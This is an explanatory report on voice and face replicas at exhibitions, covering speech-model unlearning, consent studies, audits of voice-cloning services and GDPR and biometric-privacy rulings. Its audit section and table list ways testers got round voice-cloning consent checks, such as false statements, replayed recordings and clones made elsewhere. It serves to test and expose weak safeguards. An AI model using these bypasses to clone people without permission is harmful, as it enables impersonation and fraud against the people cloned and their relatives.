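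Repeating the removal for everybody at each new request would prevent this, but the provider would have to keep the recordings of everyone who had asked for deletion. The researchers call this the "data retention paradox". Their own method, CORTIS, discards the recordings after each request. It changes only the 30% of parameters that matter most for the new person and least for everyone else, and it strips out of each change δ the part that would disturb earlier removals:

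δ ← δ − UUᵀδ

Here U holds the main directions in which earlier removals moved the parameters. After three requests, the removed voices scored 0.172, 0.148 and 0.124, and after five they all still scored below 0.2. Each later request took about 3.5 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 29 hours for Teacher-Guided Unlearning. The removals also lowered the score for the other voices from 0.649 to 0.527 over the five requests.

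If one in a thousand of the 170,000 people who used the null² app asked for removal, there would be 170 requests. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) tested removing up to 100 people at once from the speech model StyleTTS2. It measured how well similarity scores separated the removed voices from the rest, where 1 means complete separation and 0.5 means none. The best method scored 0.95 for one person, 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100. At 100, the model reproduced removed voices almost as faithfully as the others. The voice it substituted for a removed one also tended to resemble somebody else on the removal list.

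Results may not carry over between models either. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, re-ran Teacher-Guided Unlearning on the F5-TTS model. The process took 430 hours on two graphics processors and lowered the similarity of removed voices only from 0.657 to 0.510, while other voices fell almost as much, from 0.678 to 0.549. They were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason than the inventors of Teacher-Guided Unlearning to tune it well, but a studio's engineers would be in much the same position.

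### Faces and avatars

An operator can delete a rigged avatar of one visitor as a file, but shared face generators raise the same problem as shared speech models. *PIU* (2026) deals with a generator that produces a face from an identity embedding, much as a zero-shot speech model produces a voice from a speaker embedding. The method retrains a few layers so that the removed person's embedding produces a different face, called the "anchor". The anchor should not be a real person's face, because that person would then appear in place of the one removed.

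*LEGATO* (2026) describes a demanding test for a 3D face generator. The developer removes a person using a single picture, then checks whether the generator can still reproduce them from other pictures. A venue should insist on this test, because blocking one photograph does little for someone with hundreds online. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removes many faces from such a generator, together or one after another, by learning a separate substitute for each. According to *ROVER*, successive removals can conflict, and deliberate attacks can weaken or undo them.

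### Blocking a voice means recognising it

A zero-shot model can copy voices that were not in its training data, so it can refuse to copy a particular person only if something in the system can tell that person's voice apart from others. The obvious way to do this is to keep a list of people to refuse, with a voice template for each. To honour a person's request to be forgotten, the studio would then have to store a file that identifies their voice.

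Lee and colleagues' system keeps a pool of voice embeddings from people who have opted out. When somebody supplies a matching sample, the system steers the model's internal values towards an average of 30 other speakers. This needs no retraining, leaves everybody else's clones untouched and works for people the model never trained on. But for those people it lowered similarity only from 0.668 to 0.488, so the result may still sound a good deal like them. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a system that leaves chosen speakers out of its transcripts, which also needs a short recording of each one.

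Filters can also misidentify speakers. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a simple filter that compared each new sample with stored recordings of the blocked people and substituted another voice when it found a match. With 15 people blocked, similarity for everyone else fell from 0.87 to 0.64, about the same level as for the blocked people, so the filter was evidently replacing voices it should have left alone. When a filter was always given the speaker's correct identity, similarity for the others stayed at 0.87.

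A blocklist also raises a legal problem, because it exists to recognise people and so falls within Article 9 of the GDPR. After Marta asked for deletion, the studio would need her explicit consent to hold data about her that is more strictly protected than the data it held before.

The simplest way to resolve the conflict is to let her choose. The studio deletes everything by default but offers to keep one encrypted template, used only to recognise and refuse her voice. Companies do something similar when they keep an email address on a do-not-contact list. A public figure who expects impersonators might well accept the offer, but most museum visitors would probably prefer to have everything deleted.

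CORTIS moves the block into the model's parameters, so the studio can discard the recordings. The method still keeps importance scores and directions computed from removed people's speech, and Kim, Kang and colleagues did not test whether these could identify anybody. The block also discloses information, because anyone with a recording of Marta could feed it to the model and, if a stranger's voice came back, guess that she had asked for removal.

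Another approach is to recognise the recording instead of the person. *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trains open-source speech models to reject samples that carry a hidden audio mark. A museum could mark every recording and every line its replicas speak, without needing a template. But the mark protects only marked audio, and only against models trained to detect it. *MUTE* (2026) alters a clip to make it harder to misuse, but an attacker who has an unprotected recording of the same speaker can still clone the voice.

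An exhibit does better to check for permission than for refusal. Its booth accepts sound only from its own microphone and clones only the person who has just agreed, so nobody has to join an opt-out list to be protected from it. An online service can get close to this by checking that the voice sample matches a live reading of a consent statement, then deleting both voice templates. These controls work only while the operator keeps the model on its own servers, because anyone can run the model without the check once its parameters are public.

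### What a venue can truthfully promise

| System | A promise the venue can keep | A promise it should not make |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit that reacts and keeps nothing | "We delete your recording within seconds." | That nothing remains, if technicians save test copies |
| Zero-shot clone | "On this date we delete your recording, your embedding and the saved speech." | That nobody can clone your voice |
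| Model or add-on tuned to one visitor | "We delete the model that speaks in your voice." | That suppliers hold no copy, unless the contract forbids it and the venue has checked |
| Avatar of one visitor | "We delete the avatar and everything we used to build it." | That clips filmed by other visitors will disappear |
| Shared model trained on many visitors | "We will leave your recording out of the next version, due on this date, and then delete the current one." | That approximate unlearning has erased your data |
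| Shared model with a block | "This model refused to copy your voice when we tested it on this date. To block you, we keep this template." | That the block is permanent or covers other companies' models |

A promise to remove someone from a shared model is the hardest to reconcile with the GDPR's usual one-month deadline for erasure requests. A studio that retrained once a year would miss the deadline for most people, and one that retrained for every request could hardly afford to run the model. A studio can avoid the problem by never training a shared model on visitors' data. If a replica needs a voice but not the visitor's own, the studio can use a synthetic voice that isn't any real person's, like the two built-in voices that Saygili and colleagues designed for their system.

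## Studies of whether consent works in practice

Even if a venue can keep every promise it makes, it may not get real consent, because visitors have to notice the request, understand it and feel free to refuse. Experiments in museums and on websites have measured how often people notice and read such requests. Consumer groups have tested whether voice-cloning services check for the speaker's consent, and surveys cover what people say they read and what worries them.

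### Signs at a museum exhibit

Museum researchers often film visitors to learn how they use an exhibit. Many put up a sign and treat anyone who walks past it as having agreed. Gutwill (2002), in *Gaining Visitor Consent for Research*, tested whether visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, noticed such signs. Researchers recorded people at one exhibit, with the camera and microphones in plain view. Signs in English and Spanish, with a large photograph of a video camera, announced the filming, explained its purpose and invited anyone who objected to come back later.

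In a pilot with 18 visitors, nine noticed the sign and three said they had read and understood it. The museum then roped off the exhibit, leaving two entrances with a sign at each, and interviewers stopped 213 adults on their way out. Of these, 75% had read and understood the sign, 28 had not noticed it, and 24 had noticed it but not understood it.

Only eight of these 52 uninformed visitors said the filming bothered them, seven of them only "a little". Five of the eight felt they couldn't play around freely on camera, and the other three complained that they didn't know how the museum would use the tape. Two of the 52 would have avoided the exhibit had they known, and nobody took up the offer to erase the tape. Visitors who had understood the sign were bothered about as often (22 of about 160).

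These answers probably understate how much the filming bothered people. Interviewers asked about it only after explaining that the video was for research and that the museum would blur faces and alter voices before showing it. People also tend to be polite to staff face to face. And interviewers spoke only to people who had gone in, so the sample left out anyone who read the sign and walked away. A museum that wanted to know how many people object to a scanning booth would also have to count those who turn back.

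*Gaining Visitor Consent for Research II* (Gutwill, 2003) describes a follow-up in which the museum added small signs to the exhibits and the ropes, and fixed a blinking light and a label to the camera. Interviewers asked 200 adults leaving the area whether they knew about the filming and, if so, how. Of these, 197 (99%) knew.

| Cue | Mentioned unprompted | Mentioned when asked about it |
|---|---|---|
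| Signs at the entrances to the area | 88% | 92% |
| Small signs on the exhibits | 53% | 78% |
| Video camera | 30% | 46% |
| Sign at the museum's front door | 18% | Not asked |
| Signs on the ropes | 18% | Not asked |
| Microphones | 17% | Not asked |
| Blinking light and label on the camera | 5% | 17% |

Hardly anyone noticed the blinking light, which supports the regulator's complaint that the recording light on Meta's camera glasses does too little to inform people nearby. The sign at the front door also did poorly, so a venue shouldn't rely on a notice at the ticket desk to cover an exhibit three rooms away. Gutwill noticed, but did not measure, that the extra signs led more visitors to talk to each other about being on camera.

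A third Exploratorium study, by Sindorf, Gutwill and Garcia-Luis (2015), compared six versions of the signs and layout in interviews with 255 adults. Large headlines, a realistic camera icon and a colourful background all helped. In the best version with three languages, 92% knew about the filming. If the groups were equal, each version was tested with only about 40 people, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

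Together the studies show that a museum can make nearly everyone aware of a camera if it repeats the message at the exhibit. But the interviewers asked whether people knew about the filming, not whether they knew what would happen to the tape. Awareness may be enough for an exhibit that reacts to a visitor and keeps no data. A replica needs much more explanation, since visitors also need to know who will hold it, for how long, and which strangers may interact with it. In the EU, walking past a sign isn't valid consent, so the studies are most useful for working out how to inform bystanders.

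When researchers at Oregon State University planned to record visitors at Hatfield, its marine science centre, they cited the more reassuring finding from the Exploratorium, that few uninformed visitors had minded. They also planned to assume parental consent for pupils on school trips, because parents would already have signed a permission slip for the visit. School officials were to tell parents about the research, but the slip itself would cover only the visit, not the recording.

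Gutwill's first paper describes a stricter method, which Crowley and Callanan used at a children's museum in San Jose. They stopped every visitor at the entrance, explained the study and gave a sticker to those who signed a form. A camera operator started recording only when somebody with a sticker arrived. People without stickers kept joining in, which forced the operator to stop. Asking everyone also takes more work as attendance rises. A booth for one person at a time avoids most of these problems, because each visitor can answer for herself at the machine.

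### Reading a consent screen

A screen with a button gets a clear answer from each visitor, but people may press the button without reading the text. In the best-known experiment on this, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to sign up. Those who opened it spent 73 seconds on average on a text that should have taken about half an hour. The terms of service let the company share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and take their first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses.

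The experiment shows that a click is very weak evidence of understanding when the text is long. NameDrop's policies were far longer than a seven-line consent screen, so the experiment doesn't show that people would ignore a short text.

Layout matters as well as length. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people different versions of website pop-ups asking for consent to tracking. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the effect was large, and people's views on tracking presumably didn't change between pop-ups. A high rate of agreement may therefore reflect the design of the screen more than people's views. A museum that offers separate, unticked choices for the body, the voice and later venues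 should expect fewer people to agree to everything, and shouldn't treat this as a design fault.

Both experiments tested cookie pop-ups on ordinary websites, so their results don't show how carefully people would read a request to scan their body or clone their voice. A visitor might read more carefully because the request is unusual, or less carefully because a friend is waiting and the machine looks fun.

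A venue could find out for itself at little cost. It would show each visitor one of two consent screens, chosen at random, and then ask three questions: who holds the replica, when will it disappear, and can strangers talk to it? The number of visitors needed for each screen is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of visitors who answer correctly after each screen, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 60% answer correctly after the old screen and the museum hopes for 75% after the new one, it needs about 150 visitors per screen, which a busy booth could manage in a few days. The museum should also record how many people refuse, since a visitor can understand the screen and still feel unable to say no.

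### Testing the checks on voice cloning

Experiments like these test whether users understand the consent request. Voice cloning adds a different problem, because the user may not be the person whose voice is being cloned. Auditors can test whether a service allows this by trying to clone someone else's voice.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tested six free or cheap voice cloning services in a study published in March 2025. Brookman (2025) describes the method in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The testers chose services with a range of safeguards and tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with four: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These services only asked the user to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming a legal right to clone the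 voice.

Descript and Resemble AI made users speak a specific phrase before cloning a voice. According to NBC Miami, the testers got round Resemble AI's live recording by playing audio from a computer. Descript's check held up better because it required a particular consent statement, which an impostor would struggle to fake without first cloning the voice on another service, but four other services would have made that clone. Like Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, Descript also asked new customers for no more than a name or an email address, so it would have had difficulty tracing an impostor who got through.

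Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that some of the information came from the companies themselves, and that not all of them replied. These limits affect estimates of how common weak safeguards are, but matter much less for the finding that a particular safeguard fails, since one successful attempt is enough to show that. The test can't measure how often real users clone people without permission.

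At least one of the four, Speechify, has since changed its process and now shows users a script to read aloud. But when testers for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) tried it, the software did not check that the words matched the script. Users could say anything, or skip the script by uploading a file. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and Joe Biden, and had the Biden clone repeat a 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Speechify's voices also read known scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money.

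Law students at UCLA prepared the complaint to persuade regulators to act, so they were looking for faults. But anyone with an account can test their central claim. A script that nobody checks may be worse than a tick box, because a museum choosing a supplier could easily see the script and conclude that the service verifies consent. The museum should test this by trying to clone a staff member's voice, with their permission, from an old recording.

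ElevenLabs, one of the four in 2025, acknowledges in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) that bad actors could use voice AI to deceive voters, and describes its work to prevent and detect misuse. The company's own account does not replace a new test by outsiders.

Saygili and colleagues describe in unusual detail how a developer can check consent. For their fine-tuned "professional" clones, the speaker must read a random sentence aloud in the browser. The sentence is one of about three million combinations and expires after 15 minutes. Speech recognition software checks the words, and a second program compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. The company asks for separate consent to this comparison, and its seven-day limit on keeping uploads applies here too.

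In a test with 13 consenting speakers, the check wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and wrongly accepted 0.45% of impostors, or about 11 of 2,460 comparisons. The rejection rate must be an estimate rather than a count, because it is based on only 84 comparisons and 0.5% of 84 is less than one. Even with no failures in 84 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. The 13 speakers also make only 78 pairs, which may not include two people who sound much alike. A sister or a good mimic could be wrongly accepted more often than a stranger.

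The test used human impostors, not cloned voices. The company's service refuses to generate any sentence that a speaker is currently supposed to read, but an impostor could use another company's service, and 15 minutes is plenty of time to make a clone there. The check therefore probably has the same weakness that remained in Descript's.

The company does not apply this check to instant clones. According to the paper, the only safeguard against their misuse is the user's statement of consent. The developers have no special policy for the voices of public figures and do not yet watermark the audio, though they plan to add watermarks and a live check. Disclosing these gaps makes the paper more credible, since its authors sell the service, but nobody independent has tested the stronger check.

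| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, PlayHT, Lovo (2025) | A tick or similar statement | Make a false statement |
| Speechify (2026) | A tick and a script to read | Read something else, or upload a file |
| Resemble AI (2025) | Phrase recorded live | Play a recording from a computer |
| Descript (2025) | Recorded consent statement | Clone the voice on another service first |
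| Alania-2, instant (2026) | Statement of consent | Make a false statement |
| Alania-2, professional (2026) | Random sentence, matched to the uploaded voice | Probably a clone made on another service |

Consumer Reports also recommends that companies consider supervising voice cloning instead of leaving customers to do it themselves. An exhibition booth with its own microphone and a member of staff beside it can follow this advice more easily than an app that visitors use at home.

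### What people say about privacy and cloning

Surveys reach far more people than experiments, but they rely on self-reports. Kishimoto cites an earlier survey by his team in Japan, in which about 70% of respondents outside the data business said they did not check privacy policies. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy*, a 2023 survey of about 5,100 US adults, 56% said they always, almost always or often clicked "agree" without reading privacy policies.

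The two figures are not directly comparable, because one question is about a general habit and the other is about how often people skip the text. Both probably overstate how much people read. In the NameDrop experiment, a participant who spent a minute glancing at text that takes half an hour to read could honestly have said that she had checked it. Some visitors to Expo 2025 commented that even the summaries of the impact assessments were too long, which is also consistent with people reading little.

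Evidence about voice cloning comes mostly from people who chose to speak up. More than 75,000 consumers have urged the US Federal Trade Commission to crack down on fraud with cloned voices, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*. The petition shows that many people feel strongly, but it doesn't count those who disagree, so it can't show what share of the public agrees.

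In 2024 Consumer Reports also asked people across the country whether a scammer had ever phoned them with an imitation of a familiar voice. The replies Brookman quotes include one from a person with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence who was fooled by a caller who sounded like a nephew. The stories show that the harm of a cloned voice often falls on relatives, who are not asked for consent. They do not prove that software made the voices, since a frightened grandparent on a bad line might also believe an ordinary impression.

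Sharma and colleagues' incident reports came from voice actors, internet personalities and political staff as well as ordinary people. They argue that celebrities such as Scarlett Johansson can get help from lawyers and platforms, while lesser-known people whose voices are easy to find online have less protection and so make better targets. This is a reason to expect the strongest objections from people who earn a living with their voices but can't afford a lawsuit. Measuring who objects most would require asking a random sample of each group the same question, which the study did not do.

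Answers to a survey question about voice cloning would depend heavily on its wording. "Are you worried about AI voice cloning?" brings scammers to mind, while "May this museum use your voice in this exhibit until 30 June?" specifies one organisation, one purpose and one end date. *Museum Visitor Comfort When Sharing Personal Information for Evaluation* (Meyer, Heimlich and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews that asked 114 visitors under what conditions they would be comfortable sharing sensitive information for a museum's own research, which is a more useful approach. Their answers can't safely be applied to talking replicas, but the same question would suit a study of them.

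### Why worried people still take part

About 170,000 people made replicas for the null² pavilion at a time when many people were alarmed about cloned voices. Some people may well have been in both groups, and there are several competing explanations for this.

People who consent to a body scan or voice clone may not know what they are agreeing to. In the NameDrop experiment, almost nobody noticed terms that should have alarmed them. The Exploratorium's results suggest that knowing may not change many people's decisions, since only two of the 52 visitors who were unaware of the filming would have avoided the exhibit had they known. But the museum offered to blur visitors' faces, and discovering afterwards that a replica of oneself speaks to strangers is more serious.

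Another possibility is that they knew the risk and thought it worth taking. At the 2022 workshop in Osaka that Kishimoto describes, one view among students was that sharing data felt fine once the benefit was clear. A chance to meet your own double is a clear benefit, and people can accept a risk that worries them.

The two reasons that Kishimoto gives for careless consent, trust in the company and the lack of an alternative, may also play a part. Lack of an alternative explains why visitors accepted the long policy attached to Expo tickets, but trust better explains consent to an optional app. The stories that Brookman quotes suggest that people who fear cloning are mostly thinking of criminals, and they are unlikely to see a museum or a world's fair that way. If so, their worry does not conflict with their consent, because the two concern different people. Their trust would still be misplaced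 if the museum's supplier kept the voice.

Finally, the setting may determine whether people consent, even when they understand what they are agreeing to and don't feel resigned to it. If moving one button can change the answers of more than a fifth of people, then a queue, a bright screen and an excited friend could do the same.

Trust, curiosity and a poor idea of what happens after the show probably explain most participation in an optional booth. This is a guess from thin evidence, but a venue could test it by sending each person a short message a month after the visit. The message would say where the replica is and who has met it, with two equally large buttons to keep it or delete it. People who had weighed the choice properly at the booth would rarely press delete, so many deletions would suggest that people had agreed because of the queue or a misunderstanding. The venue should count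 only those who press a button, because the others may be content or the message may have gone to spam.

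## Regulators' and courts' decisions on scanning the public

People who agree to a scan because of a queue or a reward may not have given valid consent. Regulators and courts have ruled on several such cases. Most concern the World project, called Worldcoin until 2024, which scanned the eyes of passers-by and paid them in cryptocurrency. Others concern a trade fair, a football club, an airport operator and a theme park.

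### How the World project scanned people

Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, launched the project in July 2023. A person who registers gets a World ID, which can prove to a website that its holder is human and has registered only once. Registration takes place at the Orb, a spherical camera. As the Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), describes it, the process originally worked like this:

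1. The person installs an app, ticks a consent box and confirms that they are at least 18.
2. The Orb checks that a real person is in front of it and photographs their eyes.
3. Software inside the Orb converts the pattern of the iris into an iris code, a string of zeros and ones.
4. A server compares the new code with every code it already holds.
5. If none of them matches, the server stores the new code so that it can turn the person away if they try to register again.

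The comparison in step 4 relies on the share of positions at which two codes differ:

d = differing positions / all positions

Two scans of the same eye differ less than scans of different eyes. People who registered could claim the project's own cryptocurrency.

### The Spanish halt

On 6 March 2024 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting data in Spain and to block the data it already held. According to the AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024), people had complained that the company gave them too little information, did not let them withdraw their consent and scanned minors.

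Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) temporarily halted Worldcoin under Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national regulator act alone for up to three months when people urgently need protection. A German regulator would normally have led the case because Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, had its European base in Germany. The company appealed, but Spain's National Court upheld the halt, ruling that protecting personal data took priority over a company's commercial interests (JURIST, *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency's decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin*, 2024). When the three months ended, the company made a legally binding commitment not to operate in Spain until the Bavarian authority reached a final decision (AEPD, *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*, 2024).

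An urgent order like this could do an exhibition more harm than a fine. The AEPD acted on complaints, before any full investigation was complete. A three-month order would close a six-month show's booth for half its run.

### Why the claim of anonymity mattered

BayLDA (2024) announced its decision on the Worldcoin project on 19 December 2024. It had been looking into the project since before its launch. The decision is addressed to the Worldcoin Foundation, a Cayman Islands body that was then the controller.

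The foundation's main defence was that iris codes are not personal data. If that were right, the GDPR would not apply to them, so the foundation could keep them without consent and nobody could make it delete theirs. It had already acted on this view in May 2024, when it replaced each code with two "shares". It reported that it had erased the originals and described the erasure as voluntary. Users had been able to request deletion for about five weeks that spring, but after the change the foundation saw no duty to delete the shares. *The iris business in Latin America* (2026), by Lucía Camacho of Derechos Digitales, argues that this is part of a wider pattern in which technology companies convert personal data into other kinds of information and so find it easier to evade regulators.

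The foundation argued that it stored no names with the codes and that nobody could rebuild an iris from one. The regulator replied that neither point mattered, because each person's iris produces a different code, so the code itself distinguishes that person. The foundation relied on this when it used the codes to decide whom to register and who could be paid.

In the regulator's view, splitting the codes between two companies was pseudonymisation at most. Each company held one share, but both worked on the foundation's instructions and stored their shares with the same cloud provider, so the foundation could recombine them. Even if the shares stayed separate, each company could calculate part of the similarity score, and the combined result still showed whether somebody had registered before. The regulator left open whether its answer would change if an independent organisation held some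 of the shares on its own authority.

The CJEU's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* nine months later would probably not have changed the outcome for the foundation, because the foundation controlled the whole system and did not just receive coded data. An exhibition that splits a voice embedding between two of its own suppliers would be in the same position.

### Recognising a person without knowing their name

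The foundation also denied that Article 9 applied, saying it checked only whether somebody was a new or existing user, not who they were. BayLDA disagreed, because comparing a person's template with a database to recognise them is identification, with or without a name. It distinguished this from categorisation, in which software reads a trait such as age or hair colour directly from a face without comparing anything with stored templates.

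NTT's pavilion in Osaka categorised visitors when it estimated their age group to choose a singing voice. An exhibit that recognises a returning visitor's face so that her replica can greet her is identifying her, and in the EU it would need her explicit consent even if it never learned her name. A speaker embedding that only makes an avatar talk is not compared with other data to identify anyone. The Bavarian reasoning therefore supports the narrow reading of Article 9, which usually excludes embeddings used for replicas.

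The decision is less clear about one-to-one checks, such as a cloning service's test that the person reading a consent statement is the person in the sample. It quotes a 2015 Council document, according to which Article 9 would not cover "simple authentication", but also EDPB guidelines that treat authentication as special-category processing. A venue would be safer following the EDPB guidelines.

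### The Bavarian order on deletion

The foundation used a tick box in the app to ask for consent only to making the code and comparing it with others. To store the code afterwards, it relied on its legitimate interest in preventing people from registering twice. Users could therefore withdraw consent only between ticking the box and finishing at the Orb, a period of a few minutes to a few days.

The regulator found that this was misleading and that the foundation had no legal ground for storage. The foundation could prevent double registration without permanently keeping everyone's code, whether or not they wanted to stay registered. The regulator also objected that the foundation's interest would last as long as the project, so accepting it would allow indefinite storage. A company that keeps visitors' replicas for as long as its platform survives could face the same objection.

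The regulator ordered the foundation to:

- delete, within a week, the codes and shares collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024;
- give users a way to request erasure within a month;
- obtain explicit consent for storage within two months;
- stop using stored data for comparisons until it had done the last two.

The regulator also reprimanded the foundation for storing the codes as plain text for almost ten months. It threatened penalty payments of €50,000 or €5,000 for each unmet order, or €440,000 in all, which is small for a project of this size. It reserved the right to impose a fine, and left the DPIA and the protection of minors to separate decisions. The foundation appealed, and the deadlines start only when the decision becomes final.

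The foundation had complained that it could not delete everything in a week. The regulator answered that Article 25 already required the foundation to build a system that could delete data promptly, and that a controller must erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody asks. The order covers the shares as well as the codes, so it applies to files computed from the original capture. A similar order against a museum could cover its embeddings and voice models.

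The order may also affect people scanned outside Europe. The GDPR applied because the foundation had a subsidiary in Munich that helped design the system and had made 134 contributions to its published code by April 2024. The order covers codes collected in the context of the subsidiary's activities, and its wording does not limit this to people scanned in the EU. A pavilion in Asia could therefore come under the GDPR if its operator has a European subsidiary that helps build the replica system.

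### Payment and free consent

In Kenya, the project's agents scanned people in 2023 in exchange for tokens that the claimants valued at about 7,000 shillings, or 50 US dollars. The Katiba Institute, which campaigns on constitutional rights, and four other organisations went to court. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, decided on 5 May 2025, Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court held that the consent was not free, specific or informed.

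She gave several reasons. People in need might find the tokens impossible to refuse, and the companies had not shown that they had explained the long-term risks. Users gave a single consent for several purposes, and agents had often accepted the terms on their behalf. The companies had also failed to carry out a proper data protection impact assessment, sent data abroad without evidence of the required safeguards, and continued scanning after the Kenyan regulator told them to stop.

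The judge prohibited further collection without an adequate data protection impact assessment or with consent induced by cryptocurrency. She gave the companies seven days to destroy the data under the regulator's supervision. The regulator has since said the companies erased all the iris scans and related identifiers from 2023, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data after court ruling*.

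The judgment can be defended against the objection that cancelling a poor person's agreement because she needed the money denies that she can judge her own interests. Adults do take part in paid medical trials, but volunteers in properly run trials learn the risks and can leave. In Kenya, the claimants argued, people had no realistic way to withdraw, so they were giving up control of their data permanently for one payment. Even without the tokens, the poor explanations and the agents who clicked for them would have undermined their consent.

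Other regulators have been wary of payment too. The Bavarian authority thought that the combination of a reward, permanent storage and no way to withdraw gave the impression that the foundation wanted to buy people's iris codes. It did not decide whether the reward made people's consent invalid, and left that question to another investigation. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, ordered the company to stop paying for scans because money could interfere with a free choice.

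For an exhibition, the size of the reward matters, and so does what happens to it if the visitor withdraws consent. The safest reward is the replica itself, because a visitor who withdraws then loses only what the scan produced.

### The attempt to return to Spain

In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it would reopen in Barcelona in February. It had changed the system so that users kept their biometric data on their phones, and it described data leaving the Orb as anonymised. It planned to offer benefits such as digital subscriptions and local services instead of tokens.

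AEPD (2026) responded with a formal warning, which a regulator can issue when planned processing may break the GDPR. It thought the iris code still appeared to be biometric data. It also doubted how much control users had, because they could reach the data on their phones only through the company's app. The company's DPIAs had not settled whether the scan was necessary and proportionate, including whether a method without biometrics would do. In the privacy documents it checked, the AEPD could not find the legal basis for the biometric processing or an explanation of how people could exercise their rights. MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reported on 16 February that the company had postponed the relaunch.

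The AEPD's point about phones would also apply to replica apps such as Mirrored Body. Storing a replica on the visitor's phone gives her little independence from the developer if it works only in the developer's app. She should be able to delete it, and preferably export it, without the developer's help.

### A trade fair, a football club and airports

Three other Spanish cases concern organisations that scanned people they already dealt with, and the fault in each was the DPIA.

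GSMA, the mobile industry body that runs the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, offered face recognition to people attending the 2021 event so they could enter without showing a document. An invited speaker complained about having to upload her passport details. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, fined GSMA €200,000 for breaching Article 35 of the GDPR, and in 2023 it rejected GSMA's request to reconsider. GSMA had written a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but the AEPD found that it existed in name only because it did not properly examine the risks or whether face recognition was necessary and proportionate.

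FC Barcelona used its members' faces and voices to verify their identities when it updated its membership records. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) found that the club had not carried out an adequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and fined it, reportedly €500,000. This case comes closest to a replica booth in the data involved, since the club collected both faces and voices.

The largest fine, €10 million, went to the airport operator Aena for introducing face recognition for boarding without the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires. Aena said that the fine was disproportionate, that no data had leaked and that it would go to court, according to Spain in English's *Aena to challenge €10 million facial-recognition fine from Spain's data watchdog* (2025).

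Under Article 83 of the GDPR, a faulty data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is twice as high for invalid consent or a breach of Article 9. But regulators may find the DPIA requirement easier to enforce, because they can ask for the document and read it. The Bavarian authority's investigation of Worldcoin began with a request for the DPIA.

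The outcome of these cases did not depend on whether people had agreed to the scan, so a museum with a perfect consent screen could still be fined. Its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) would have to explain, for example, why the exhibit needs a visitor's own voice when a stock voice might do. The museum could not just copy a template from the booth's supplier, because the supplier does not know who will visit or what the museum plans to do with the replicas.

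### A thumbprint at Six Flags

The most important US ruling on scanning visitors concerned Six Flags Great America, a theme park in Illinois. In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought a season pass online for her 14-year-old son Alexander, who was about to visit the park on a school trip. The park scanned his thumb to issue the pass. Neither had received written information about the scan or signed anything, and the park did not say how long it would keep the print. His mother sued on his behalf.

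Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private organisations to obtain a written release before collecting a person's biometric identifiers. They must first tell the person in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long. For a child, a parent or other authorised representative must receive this information and sign the release. Organisations must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first. They may not sell the data.

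In January 2019, in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a person can sue a company for violating their rights under the Act without showing that anybody stole or misused the data. Six Flags had argued that Alexander could not sue because he had suffered no injury. The court did not decide how much Six Flags owed, and the company later settled the class action for $36 million.

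Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan counts as a separate violation. On that reading, a private museum in Chicago that negligently scanned the faces of 20,000 visitors four times each without a release could owe up to $80 million (20,000 × 4 × $1,000).

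In August 2024, the state legislature limited each person to one award when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method, which would reduce the museum's potential liability to $20 million. A museum that also took voiceprints might still owe each visitor a second award. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release, so visitors can sign on a booth's touchscreen. Federal judges initially disagreed about whether the limit applies to lawsuits already under way.

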